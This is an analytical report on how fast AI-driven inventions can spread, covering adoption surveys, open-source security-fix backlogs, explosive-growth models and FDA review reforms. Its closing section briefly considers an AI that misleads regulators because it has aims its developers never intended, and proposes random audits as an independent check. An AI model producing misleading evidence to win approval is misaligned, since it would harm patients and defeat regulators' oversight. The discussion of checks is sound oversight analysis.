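The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in the two weeks before early May. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that construction, transport and farming also lag. TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, puts the national figure for the whole second quarter of 2026 at just over 21%.

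Longer trends are hard to read because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function, which includes drafting emails. Uptake looks higher when measured by jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

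A simple model gives a sense of the speed. Economists often describe diffusion with an S-shaped curve, in which the share of adopters at time *t* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *t*₀ is the date when half have adopted and *b* sets the speed. Going from 20% to 80% takes 2.77/*b* years. The rise from 18% of American firms last winter to 21% in the spring implies that this would take them six or seven years. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from 20% to 80% of factory power.

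AI is therefore spreading among firms perhaps three times as fast as the electric motor did, though one change over a few months is weak evidence. The comparison also makes AI's spread look faster than it is, because a firm counts as a user if one employee asked a chatbot one question, while the factory figures measure how much of the work electricity did.

Uptake of AI tools is also only a proxy for uptake of the things AI invents, because a company can adopt one without the other. It could, for example, buy AI-designed batteries without using a chatbot. Inventions differ in how much change they require. A doctor can prescribe a new heart pill in the same kind of appointment as the old one, so a pill should spread faster than an AI system that reorganises a ward. A hospital that switched to growing replacement organs would need new laboratories and staff, so it might change slowly, as the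 steam-powered factory did.

### Flaws that AI finds and people fix

Software repair is a closer test because AI makes the discovery and people have to act on it. No regulator has to approve a repair, and copying one costs almost nothing.

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source maintainers, the people who decide what goes into freely shared software, and keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in early November the ledger showed 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix.

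The trend looks worse than the total. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes and 2,096 other reported flaws in early September. VulnCheck, the security firm where Garrity works, reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the number awaiting repair more than doubled over the next two months, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

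These figures almost certainly understate the repairs. More than half of the waiting reports were less than about two months old. Anthropic did not update the ledger from May until the start of September, so its records may lag behind the maintainers' work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Those companies have paid engineers and control their own code, so they may well fix flaws faster than volunteers do.

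Maintainers also have good reasons to reject some reports. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security vulnerabilities. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked. A reviewer can confirm that a bug exists even when the maintainer considers it harmless.

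Much of the queue formed before any maintainer was involved. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes the new service, which sends reports with proposed fixes to projects that opt in. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers. Whether Anthropic or the maintainers do it, human checking limits how many flaws can be handled, and faster discovery has lengthened the queue.

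### Could new firms replace the slow ones?

AI use can spread even if slow organisations never change, because faster ones can take their customers. The blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) makes this argument in reply to the investment firm Citadel Securities, which had argued that slow adoption would prevent an AI-powered growth explosion. The post accepts that old institutions move slowly, but questions whether they would survive if the productivity gap became large enough. A survey could then find that few firms used AI heavily, even though those few sold most of the goods.

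As the factory arithmetic shows, an AI-run newcomer can outcompete an existing firm only if it covers all its costs, including buildings and equipment, for less than the existing firm spends just to keep going. A superintelligence could easily achieve that in advertising, design or software, where newcomers need little equipment, and existing firms would then either copy the newcomer or close.

Even if a new hospital would be better than the existing ones, it needs a licence, licensed doctors and contracts with insurers before it can open, and many American states also require proof that the area needs another facility. Online clinics can draw some patients away from hospitals, but they can't replace the emergency ward. Electricity companies usually have a legal monopoly over the wires in their area, so a customer can buy solar panels and a battery but can't choose a rival grid. Even in the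 age of electrification, the large regional utilities grew partly because political changes freed them from town governments.

Government is the hardest institution to displace. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and no start-up may direct planes in the same airspace. Suppliers can still compete, because hospitals, utilities and governments all buy from private companies. An AI-run manufacturer could replace an older one, but the buyer would still decide when to order.

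### Could AI do the reorganising?

Factory owners needed decades of trial and error to learn how to use electric motors. *Lab vs. Life*, a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, suggests that AI might instead adapt itself to the job. It could study how an office works, redesign the process, write the training material and answer the staff's questions.

Software companies already provide some evidence for this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest. A year later, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cited companies whose engineers write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, a programming tool that had written about 90% of its own code. Those companies changed their working methods in far less than a decade. Their staff understood AI, they could usually undo mistakes, and they didn't need anyone's permission.

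Knowing how to reorganise may not be enough for hospitals, because reorganising can lose them money. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu, who develop AI for health care, explain that when insurers pay for each procedure, a tool that prevents procedures reduces the hospital's income. Many utilities have a similar problem because regulators let them earn a return on what they build, so a technology that makes a new power line unnecessary can reduce their profits. Even a superintelligence that could describe these incentives accurately might be unable to change the payment rules.

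Individual professionals can also refuse to use AI. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people with experience in medicine, law, journalism and public services. Some professionals declined tools that their organisations already offered. They worried about who would be liable for a mistake and found an algorithm's error harder to explain than a colleague's. Better AI would make fewer errors and explain them better, but someone would still have to take responsibility for those that remained.

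*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes a tool its authors' team built for a large public school system. The tool estimates children's body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer those who may need help. Early development took two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six more, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site and work around the school calendar. The tool has reached only about a dozen schools. An AI could have prepared the paperwork, but it could not have supplied the staff to see the children the tool flagged or the legal authority to share their data. Several of these conditions also protect the children, so removing them all would not be an improvement.

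### Consumers move faster

People can start using AI on their own without waiting for an institution. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Workers are also ahead of their employers in using AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in late 2025, when only 18% of firms said they used any AI.

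Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can have access to a tool without using it well. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. The second example also weakens their case, because use of the thinking models rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and had the software choose the model automatically. Changing the default removed a barrier without requiring users to learn anything.

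*AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that social media, search and smartphones, which spread in years, are better comparisons than the personal computer. The comparison is fair for cheap products that one person can try and abandon. A superintelligence would invent many such products, and they could spread very fast.

The comparison is much less useful for things that people can get only through an institution. In a 2024 survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but much of that use was for work such as transcribing notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Even if a reactor is popular, nobody can buy its power until a utility connects it.

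An institution can refuse a technology because many people already use it. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. The tools were legal, cheap and already familiar to many of the children. Students can still use them at home, but schools could not use a teaching method that an AI invented until the district allowed it.

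## Would restricted sectors hold back the whole economy?

A school district that bans AI slows down teaching, but a chip factory in the same town can carry on as before. Restrictions on schools, hospitals and power lines would hold back the whole economy only if the fast-growing parts could not grow much without the slow ones. Economists have debated this mainly in terms of explosive growth, meaning about 30% a year or more. At 30%, the world economy would double every two years and eight months. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, doubling every 35 years.

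### Housing, energy, transport and health

In his 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado asks what AI would change in four large parts of the American economy. He blames the high cost of housing in big cities mainly on land-use rules. In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, pipeline or transmission line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the Biden administration had opposed smaller crews on freight trains, and supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years. In health, he cites an estimate that the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient.

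Computers and the internet removed none of these obstacles, and American productivity has grown slowly since 2005 even though almost everyone bought a smartphone. Dourado expects AI to leave the obstacles in place too, and productivity growth to stay slow, unless people do the political work of changing the rules. He is sure that AI will disrupt the media, which need no permits but make up only about 2% of the world economy.

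His list is good evidence that new ideas alone don't make a sector productive, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because he was writing about tools such as GitHub Copilot and doubted that robots would do much for construction. Some of the obstacles he lists also aren't laws. For example, estate agents were still taking nearly 6% of the price of most American homes, which he attributes to a cartel that had survived the internet.

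Dourado acknowledges that he could be wrong. As a teenager, he watched a jerky clip over a dial-up modem and decided that online video would never work. He adds that he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would do little for economic growth.

### Why growth models predict an explosion

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses growth theory to make the opposing case. Companies can use their profits to build more machines but not more people. If AI can do people's work, companies can in effect build workers too. Some of the new workers do research, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so doubling the machines and the AI workers more than doubles output. The extra output pays for still more of both, and growth speeds up.

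This can happen even though new ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose that 1% more machines and AI workers raise output directly by *β*%. Erdil and Besiroglu take from earlier research an estimate that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. Growth then accelerates if

*β* + 0.32 > 1,

so *β* only has to exceed 0.68. If AI could replace labour completely, a copy of every factory, office and worker should produce as much as the originals, which would make *β* about 1. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

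In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Sam Hammond objects that such models leave out much of what makes countries rich. People who move from a poor country to the United States immediately close at least 40% of the wage gap with Americans, although their skills haven't changed. He concludes that technology and institutions matter more than the number of workers and machines. He also doubts that gains in one business add up across an economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but its customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help make them.

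Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but he doesn't expect growth of 30% a year to last. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of around 10% a year. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base and that present institutions could not cope with 30% growth in a rich economy. In his view, anyone who expects growth to overcome the regulatory obstacles is implicitly forecasting "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime.

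This is a fair warning about pipelines, power lines and anything else that crosses other people's land, but it does not apply to every rule. Repealing a zoning limit, for example, gives landowners more freedom, though it takes away a veto that their neighbours had counted on. An economy might also grow very fast without such conflict if the growth came from industries that need few permits.

### Could regulation hold everywhere?

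In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation among the strongest objections to their conclusion. Governments could restrict the training of large models, limit the data developers may use, or bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a human supervises it. Erdil and Besiroglu still judge it "unlikely" that regulation would prevent explosive growth, because the gains would be so large that governments would want to lift their restrictions. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so a lasting limit would require more and more surveillance. They expect AI regulation to be less like nuclear power regulation and more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

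Their historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. The government eventually repealed the bans.

But England never tried to stop its own factories from using the machines, and a ban on use at home can be much easier to enforce. Cheap training might let a hobbyist build a medical AI, but a hospital could hardly hide that it was letting the AI operate on patients. Inspectors can find most of what Dourado's rules cover, such as buildings, power lines, trains and clinics. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore have a better argument that governments cannot stop people from developing AI than that they cannot keep it out of hospitals. Their argument is stronger for the world as a whole, since a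 country that restricts itself may fall behind a rival that does not.

In June 2023 Besiroglu debated the economist Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Each estimated the chance that, if AI could do most or all human tasks, growth would be at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu said 65% and Clancy said 10% to 20%.

Clancy's reasons include the many permissions that companies and workers need. Builders need planning approval and environmental assessments, drug companies need trials, and autonomous aircraft need clearance from the FAA. Lawyers, accountants, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. He thinks legislatures will update these rules for advanced AI, but slowly. No single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, so his argument depends on their combined effect, together with shortages of materials, data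 and time.

Besiroglu answered that people would have strong reasons to eliminate or bypass the rules if doing so could raise output many times over. He added, with regret, that AI might weaken workers' political influence and leave the people who profit from AI to shape regulation. Clancy objected that this reasoning assumes very powerful AI. If bottlenecks kept AI from becoming that useful, political pressure to remove them might never build up. This objection is stronger for pressure from people who already profit from AI than from those who expect to benefit, since patients, for example, can campaign for a drug they have never been allowed to take.

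A larger survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found the same kind of disagreement. It covered economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The experts expected the American economy to grow by only about 4% a year even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

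### A model with reserved tasks

Clancy explained bottlenecks by comparing the economy to an assembly line. If machines take over half the stations and do their work almost instantly, the line moves only as fast as the slowest human. But if the displaced workers can retrain and join the remaining stations, each of those stations has twice as many people and the line runs twice as fast.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a more general model, in which tasks complement each other, so that plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. A number *ρ* (rho), below zero, measures how badly tasks substitute for one another. The further it is below zero, the more the scarcest tasks hold back the rest. If each task gets an amount of work *x*, output is proportional to

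(average of *x*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*).

Let *f* be the share of tasks that stay with people. Machines may be unable to do them, but *f* can also stand for the share that law or consent reserves to humans, such as passing a prison sentence. Suppose every task starts with one unit of work, and machines then do all the unreserved tasks almost for free. Those tasks drop out of the formula, because *x*^*ρ* approaches zero when *x* is very large and *ρ* is negative. The entire workforce moves into the reserved tasks, so each of them gets 1/*f* units of work, and output rises by a factor of

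(*f* × (1/*f*)^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*) = *f*^((1−*ρ*)/*ρ*).

At *ρ* = −2, output rises about 32-fold if the law reserves a tenth of all tasks, and 2.8-fold if it reserves half.

These gains depend on workers being free to enter the reserved tasks, and many reserved tasks require a licence. A redundant accountant cannot start performing surgery, and medical schools may not take more students. If licences keep the displaced workers out, each reserved task still gets one unit of work, and output rises only by a factor of

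(*f* × 1^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*) = *f*^(1/*ρ*).

That is 3.2 when the law reserves a tenth of tasks and 1.4 when it reserves half. The second step is this reference's own calculation, not Erdil and Besiroglu's.

Both formulas describe a one-time rise in output, which counts as explosive growth only if it happens fast enough. The table, also the reference's own calculation, shows the size of the rise at *ρ* = −2 and the longest it could take with growth still averaging 30% a year.

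| Share of tasks reserved | Output if workers can move in | Longest time at 30% a year | Output if licences keep them out | Longest time at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 4.0 years | 1.4 times | 1.3 years |
| 25% | 8 times | 7.9 years | 2 times | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 32 times | 13.2 years | 3.2 times | 4.4 years |
| 5% | 89 times | 17.1 years | 4.5 times | 5.7 years |

When the law reserves a tenth of tasks, letting workers move into those tasks makes final output ten times larger. Without that movement, a 3.2-fold rise in output spread over 20 years would be growth of only about 6% a year. Real licensing falls between these two cases, because a country can train more doctors, but only over many years.

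Some rules limit output, no matter who does the work. A zoning limit on the number of homes applies whether robots or bricklayers build them, so extra workers would not add any homes. Under such rules, the lower figures are the better guide even if the work requires no licence.

AI could also help the people who do reserved work. If the law requires a doctor's signature but lets AI prepare the diagnosis, each doctor can treat more patients. If everyone in reserved work became four times as productive, output would quadruple in either case. The effect of a rule therefore depends heavily on whether it reserves a whole job for people or only the final decision.

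### How weak are the weak links?

Economists often call bottleneck tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals had stiffened in the cold, even though most other parts worked. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. He thinks AI may well accelerate growth, but only after it has automated the vast majority of weak links. He also warns that weak links could speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published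 Jones's essay, adds that organisational and political change can also be a weak link.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the same formula as the one for closed professions, except that *f* is a share of costs instead of a share of tasks. They assume *ρ* is about −2.3. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and an unlimited free supply of it would raise GDP by only about 1%. They take cognitive work to be a third of GDP, and if AI did all of it for free, output would rise by less than a fifth.

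Erdil and Besiroglu think tasks substitute for one another more easily. They rely on estimates of how well machines replace labour, which imply a *ρ* between −1.2 and −0.14. At *ρ* = −1, with a tenth of tasks reserved, output would rise 100-fold if workers could move to the reserved tasks and tenfold if they couldn't. But those estimates probably overstate how easily tasks substitute for one another. When wages rise, companies hand some tasks over to machines, and in the data this can look like one task replacing another. Nobody has measured *ρ* in an economy where machines do nine tenths of the work, so a value of −2 or lower is quite possible.

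Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, though they call their numbers preliminary. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the simulation then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer useful at that point.

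In the slower simulation, permanently leaving 3% of tasks to people has no visible effect on growth for 75 years. But it eventually lowers growth to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Reserving a few tasks for people could therefore allow a long boom but still bring it to an end.

Critics of Jones and Tonetti expect the weak links to disappear much sooner. Peter McCluskey's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that the fastest scenario in a version of their paper has growth reaching 13% by 2040. McCluskey expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks robots will do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. He doubts that growth depends on the tasks that might stay human, such as caring for dementia patients or playing professional sport. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists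 and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that Jones and Tonetti treat innovation as an improvement across all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks.

These replies are persuasive when a task is technically difficult, but much less so when the law reserves the task for humans. More research can produce a robot that cares for patients safely at night, but only a regulator or legislature can give it a nursing licence.

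### What the model leaves out

The model has a fixed list of tasks, but a new product can make a restricted task unnecessary. Dourado notes that a few pills can sometimes replace an operation by highly trained specialists. A pill needs approval only once, while surgery takes a licensed surgeon's time for every patient. New products could therefore get around a shortage of licensed workers even if licensing rules never changed. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new products to their model but left them for future research.

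The share of reserved tasks can also fall when governments change the rules. At *ρ* = −2, with workers free to move, halving that share multiplies output by 2.8, whether it starts at 50% or 10%. Later repeals add far more in money terms because the economy is already larger. But when everything else is nearly free, almost all income in the model goes to people who do the reserved work, so licensed professionals would have a great deal to lose and could resist repeal more strongly.

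The model also treats the economy as if it made one product that needs every task. In reality, people can buy more of whatever is plentiful. Suppose that software, chips and defence make up 5% of an economy and their output grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. If their prices fall as fast as their output rises, they stay at 5% of spending, and the economy grows by

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.4% a year.

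If demand for these industries' products grows enough to keep their relative prices steady, the industries soon dominate the economy, and total growth passes 30% within nine years.

Clancy expects that prices in the fastest sectors will usually fall until those sectors no longer count for much of GDP. That seems right for media, since people have only so many hours to watch films. It is less obvious for chips that run AI workers, because a company could keep finding work for more of them. The same goes for defence, where a government may keep buying as long as its rival does. Neither sector needs a drug regulator's permission, but both need factories and electricity, so the rules that hold back construction and power still affect them to some extent.

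### When a restricted sector caps the total

A restricted sector can hold back the whole economy if fast-growing sectors need its output and cannot find a substitute. For example, chip factories and data centres cannot run without electricity, so a lasting limit on new power plants and transmission lines would slow them unless companies could generate enough power on site or build abroad.

A sector can also hold back total growth because people want more of its output as they get richer. Health care has grown from about 5% of American GDP in 1960 to about 18% today. If the law allowed only a fixed number of doctors to provide care, and people kept spending more of their income on it, much of the extra money would go into higher fees, which do not count as real growth.

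By contrast, if buyers can do without a sector and are willing to spend their money elsewhere, the sector shrinks as a share of output without holding back the rest of the economy. Airlines operated for decades without supersonic flights over the United States, with little effect on other industries. A lasting ban on one engineered crop would probably have just as little effect on GDP, though it could harm the people who needed the crop.

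A fixed delay would only postpone a surge in medical output, but a lasting limit on trial capacity would hold output down. Even with such a limit, software, chips and defence could produce explosive GDP growth while patients waited for the heart drug.

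## Would governments speed up or drop the requirements?

How long patients wait for the heart drug depends partly on how many other drugs reach the regulator at the same time. Suppose an agency can decide 50 applications a year, and AI raises the number it receives to 200. The backlog grows by 150 a year. After five years, 750 applications are waiting, and a company that applies then will wait 15 years for a decision.

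If *a* applications arrive each year and the agency decides *c* of them, a queue that starts empty produces, after *t* years, a wait of

(*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c*

years. Small increases in capacity therefore help a lot. If the agency could decide 100 applications a year, the wait after five years would be five years instead of 15, and at 150 it would be 20 months. Acting late is expensive, though. An agency that reached 200 decisions a year only after the five years were up would keep pace with new applications but never clear the old 750, so every company would wait almost four years.

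A government can shorten the review queue by hiring more reviewers or giving them better tools, so that each application gets the same scrutiny sooner. It can also require less evidence or stop reviewing some products.

Governments have cleared such queues before. In the late 1980s the FDA took more than two years to review a typical new drug. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to fund reviewers, and by the end of the decade a typical review took about a year. China's regulator had about 22,000 drug applications waiting in 2015 and cleared most of them within roughly three years. It hired hundreds of reviewers, but also told companies to recheck the trial data behind some 1,600 applications and threatened to punish fraud. Companies withdrew most of those, so part of the queue was applications that should never have been filed.

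For drugs, the first backlog would probably form at the clinics that run trials, because a company has to finish its trials before it can apply for approval. Hiring more reviewers would not reduce that backlog.

### AI reviewers at the FDA

The FDA is short-staffed. The government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month (Athni 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

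FDA staff have an AI assistant, Elsa, which the agency launched in June 2025. They use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, check trial plans and choose which factories to inspect first. The FDA said more than 70% of staff were using it by December. By then the agency had also added AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task by themselves, to help with work such as reviewing applications. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 and merged more than 40 data systems, so that reviewers can search them through Elsa without uploading documents one by one. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress in April that more than 90% of FDA reviewers used AI tools.

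Those figures count users and don't measure how many more applications a reviewer can decide. Suppose reading, searching and drafting take half of a reviewer's time, and judging the evidence takes the other half. An AI that did the first half instantly would double the agency's capacity from 50 applications to 100, and applicants would still face a five-year wait after five years. To keep up with 200 applications, AI would have to do three quarters of the work, including some of the judgement.

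Current tools aren't good enough for that. Athni writes that the first version of Elsa invented studies and misdescribed real ones. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), a law firm's account of a food and drug law conference, warns that an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering whether the three were better studies. The same question can also produce different answers on different days. The FDA says its experts verify everything Elsa produces. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice that she doesn't believe the agency uses Elsa for final decisions.

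Verification takes time, and Athni points out that an error in the merged data could spread through a whole review and make it longer. Reviewers who read summaries for years may also lose the skill to notice when a summary is wrong. A superintelligence would presumably weigh studies better than any reviewer does, but the agency would still have to decide whether to let it. (FDA documents now use the phrase in another sense. As the FDA (2026) explains on its website, a presidential order has American agencies writing "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

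### The one-month review

Marty Makary, who ran the FDA until May 2026, tried to shorten the review itself. In June 2025 he announced vouchers for drugs that served a national priority, such as meeting a large medical need, lowering prices or moving production to the United States. He promised a decision on these drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. The FDA awarded the first nine vouchers that October.

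The FDA saved time by reading parts of an application before the rest arrived, talking to the company more often and having a panel of senior officials discuss the reviewers' findings. It kept the same standard of evidence. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) counts 22 vouchers and 12 approvals, several of which came at least eight months sooner than usual. One of the approvals was for the first gene therapy for a genetic form of deafness.

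Eight months is about 8% of the 8.3 years that the median new drug spends between its first human test and approval. The vouchers also did not add any reviewers. Staff who rush one application have less time for the others, so the vouchers can move 22 drugs ahead of others but not 200.

The programme had critics from the start. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The consumer group CSPI organised a public comment, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), whose signatories objected that the fast reviews endangered consumers and that politics influenced the choice of drugs. Other critics suspected that the agency favoured companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands for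 lower prices.

Makary resigned in May. Trump had reportedly planned to fire him after he hesitated to approve fruit-flavoured vapes, according to Fierce Biotech's *Makary's FDA reforms 'continue to move forward' despite leadership turmoil*. The law firm Spencer Fane mentions reports that he had also angered drug companies by publishing the agency's rejection letters and asking for more studies. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since he left. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the voucher programme and that career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in it. The health department denies that the programme was shelved.

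Several of Makary's other reforms are in doubt too. Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) notes that he announced a single-trial standard in February 2026, although the FDA had usually expected two trials. He made some policy changes in journal articles or at press conferences. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, then confirmed that informal statements like these were not official policy and would have to go through the normal process. Now Diamantas is leaving as well. The White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job in November, and Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026) reports that some analysts expect no permanent head before Trump's term ends.

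Some changes have lasted longer. In November 2025 the FDA began setting up a "plausible mechanism" pathway for diseases so rare that an ordinary trial would be impossible, according to BioSpace's *Calls for Leadership Stability and Rare Disease Follow-Through at FDA in 2026*. The agency also says it has met its first-year goals for replacing animal tests, partly with AI models of toxicity, Xtalks reports. RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* reports that in September the agency appointed permanent heads for its drug and biologics centres and a deputy commissioner for technology and AI.

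An official can create a faster path in a day by announcing it, and the next official can end it just as quickly. This matters more for drugs than for most products because a company that starts a trial today has to guess what the FDA will accept in five or more years.

### Amodei's case for lighter scrutiny

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for binding rules for the most powerful AI models, including tests by outsiders and a government power to block a release. But for AI inventions in medicine, energy and materials, he is more worried that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss dangers. His company, Anthropic, sells its models to drug companies, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

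He argues that agencies demand so many stages of testing because they assume, correctly until now, that most drug candidates don't work and many are unsafe. If AI made most candidates safe and effective, the same scrutiny would achieve less.

Some arithmetic supports him. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 1-in-40 chance of looking effective in one trial through luck, and a 1-in-1,600 chance of doing so in two. Suppose each trial also detects a drug that works 80% of the time. The share of useless drugs among those that pass then depends heavily on how many worked to begin with:

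| Drugs in the trials that really work | Useless share of those that pass one trial | Useless share of those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

If 90% of candidate drugs worked, requiring one trial would leave a smaller share of useless drugs among those approved than requiring two does when only 10% work. But the regulator would have to know this success rate before dropping the second trial, and the AI's own prediction is poor evidence of it. Trial results are better evidence. If 90 of the next 100 AI-designed drugs succeeded under the old rules, the regulator would have a good reason to relax them for the following 100. The calculation also covers only whether a drug works, and a single trial finds fewer rare side effects than two.

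Amodei's main practical proposal is to set standards now for AI-generated evidence, including simulations of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. For example, an agency might agree to accept a toxicity model once it has outperformed animal tests on 200 drugs whose effects in people are already known. Without such a standard, companies would keep running the old tests long after they became unnecessary.

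Timing is the best part of this proposal. Fakhouri estimates that even the fastest FDA guidance takes about a year to write. In the example of 200 applications and 50 decisions a year, each year of waiting adds 150 applications to the queue, which would take three years to decide at the same rate.

Replacing a trial's placebo group with old patient records, known as a synthetic control group, can save time but is risky. The weak drug that needed 800 trial patients would need only 400. At 40 recruits a month, with a year of follow-up for each, the trial would take 22 months instead of 32.

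But an ordinary trial assigns patients to the two groups at random, which evens out differences that nobody thought to measure. Comparing new patients with old records leaves those differences in place. If 10% of patients died in the years the records cover, and better nursing has since cut this to 8%, a useless drug given today will seem to prevent a fifth of deaths. An AI could adjust for better nursing if the records described it, but would otherwise have to guess.

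Amodei also asks for "more radical and flexible mechanisms" of accelerated approval, but he doesn't describe any. He asks democracies to harmonise their approval rules too, which could save a lot of work because agencies in different countries now review much of the same evidence separately.

### Can a regulator trust evidence that an AI made?

A randomised trial works even if nobody trusts or understands the drug's designer, because it shows whether patients who take the drug live longer than those who don't. A regulator who accepts a simulation instead has to trust whatever produced it.

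The AI might be wrong. It might also be misleading, because a company that profits from approval chose how to use it, or because a superintelligence had aims its developers never intended. No method available in 2026 can establish that a capable AI is honest in every case. Until one exists, approval can safely go faster only where someone can check the AI's evidence easily and without relying on the AI.

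Random audits are one such check. Suppose 5% of the compounds an AI clears as non-toxic are actually toxic. A regulator who ran real toxicity tests on 60 of the cleared compounds, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The regulator would need 60 tests whether the AI had cleared 1,000 compounds or 100,000, so the cost of auditing would not grow with the number of discoveries.

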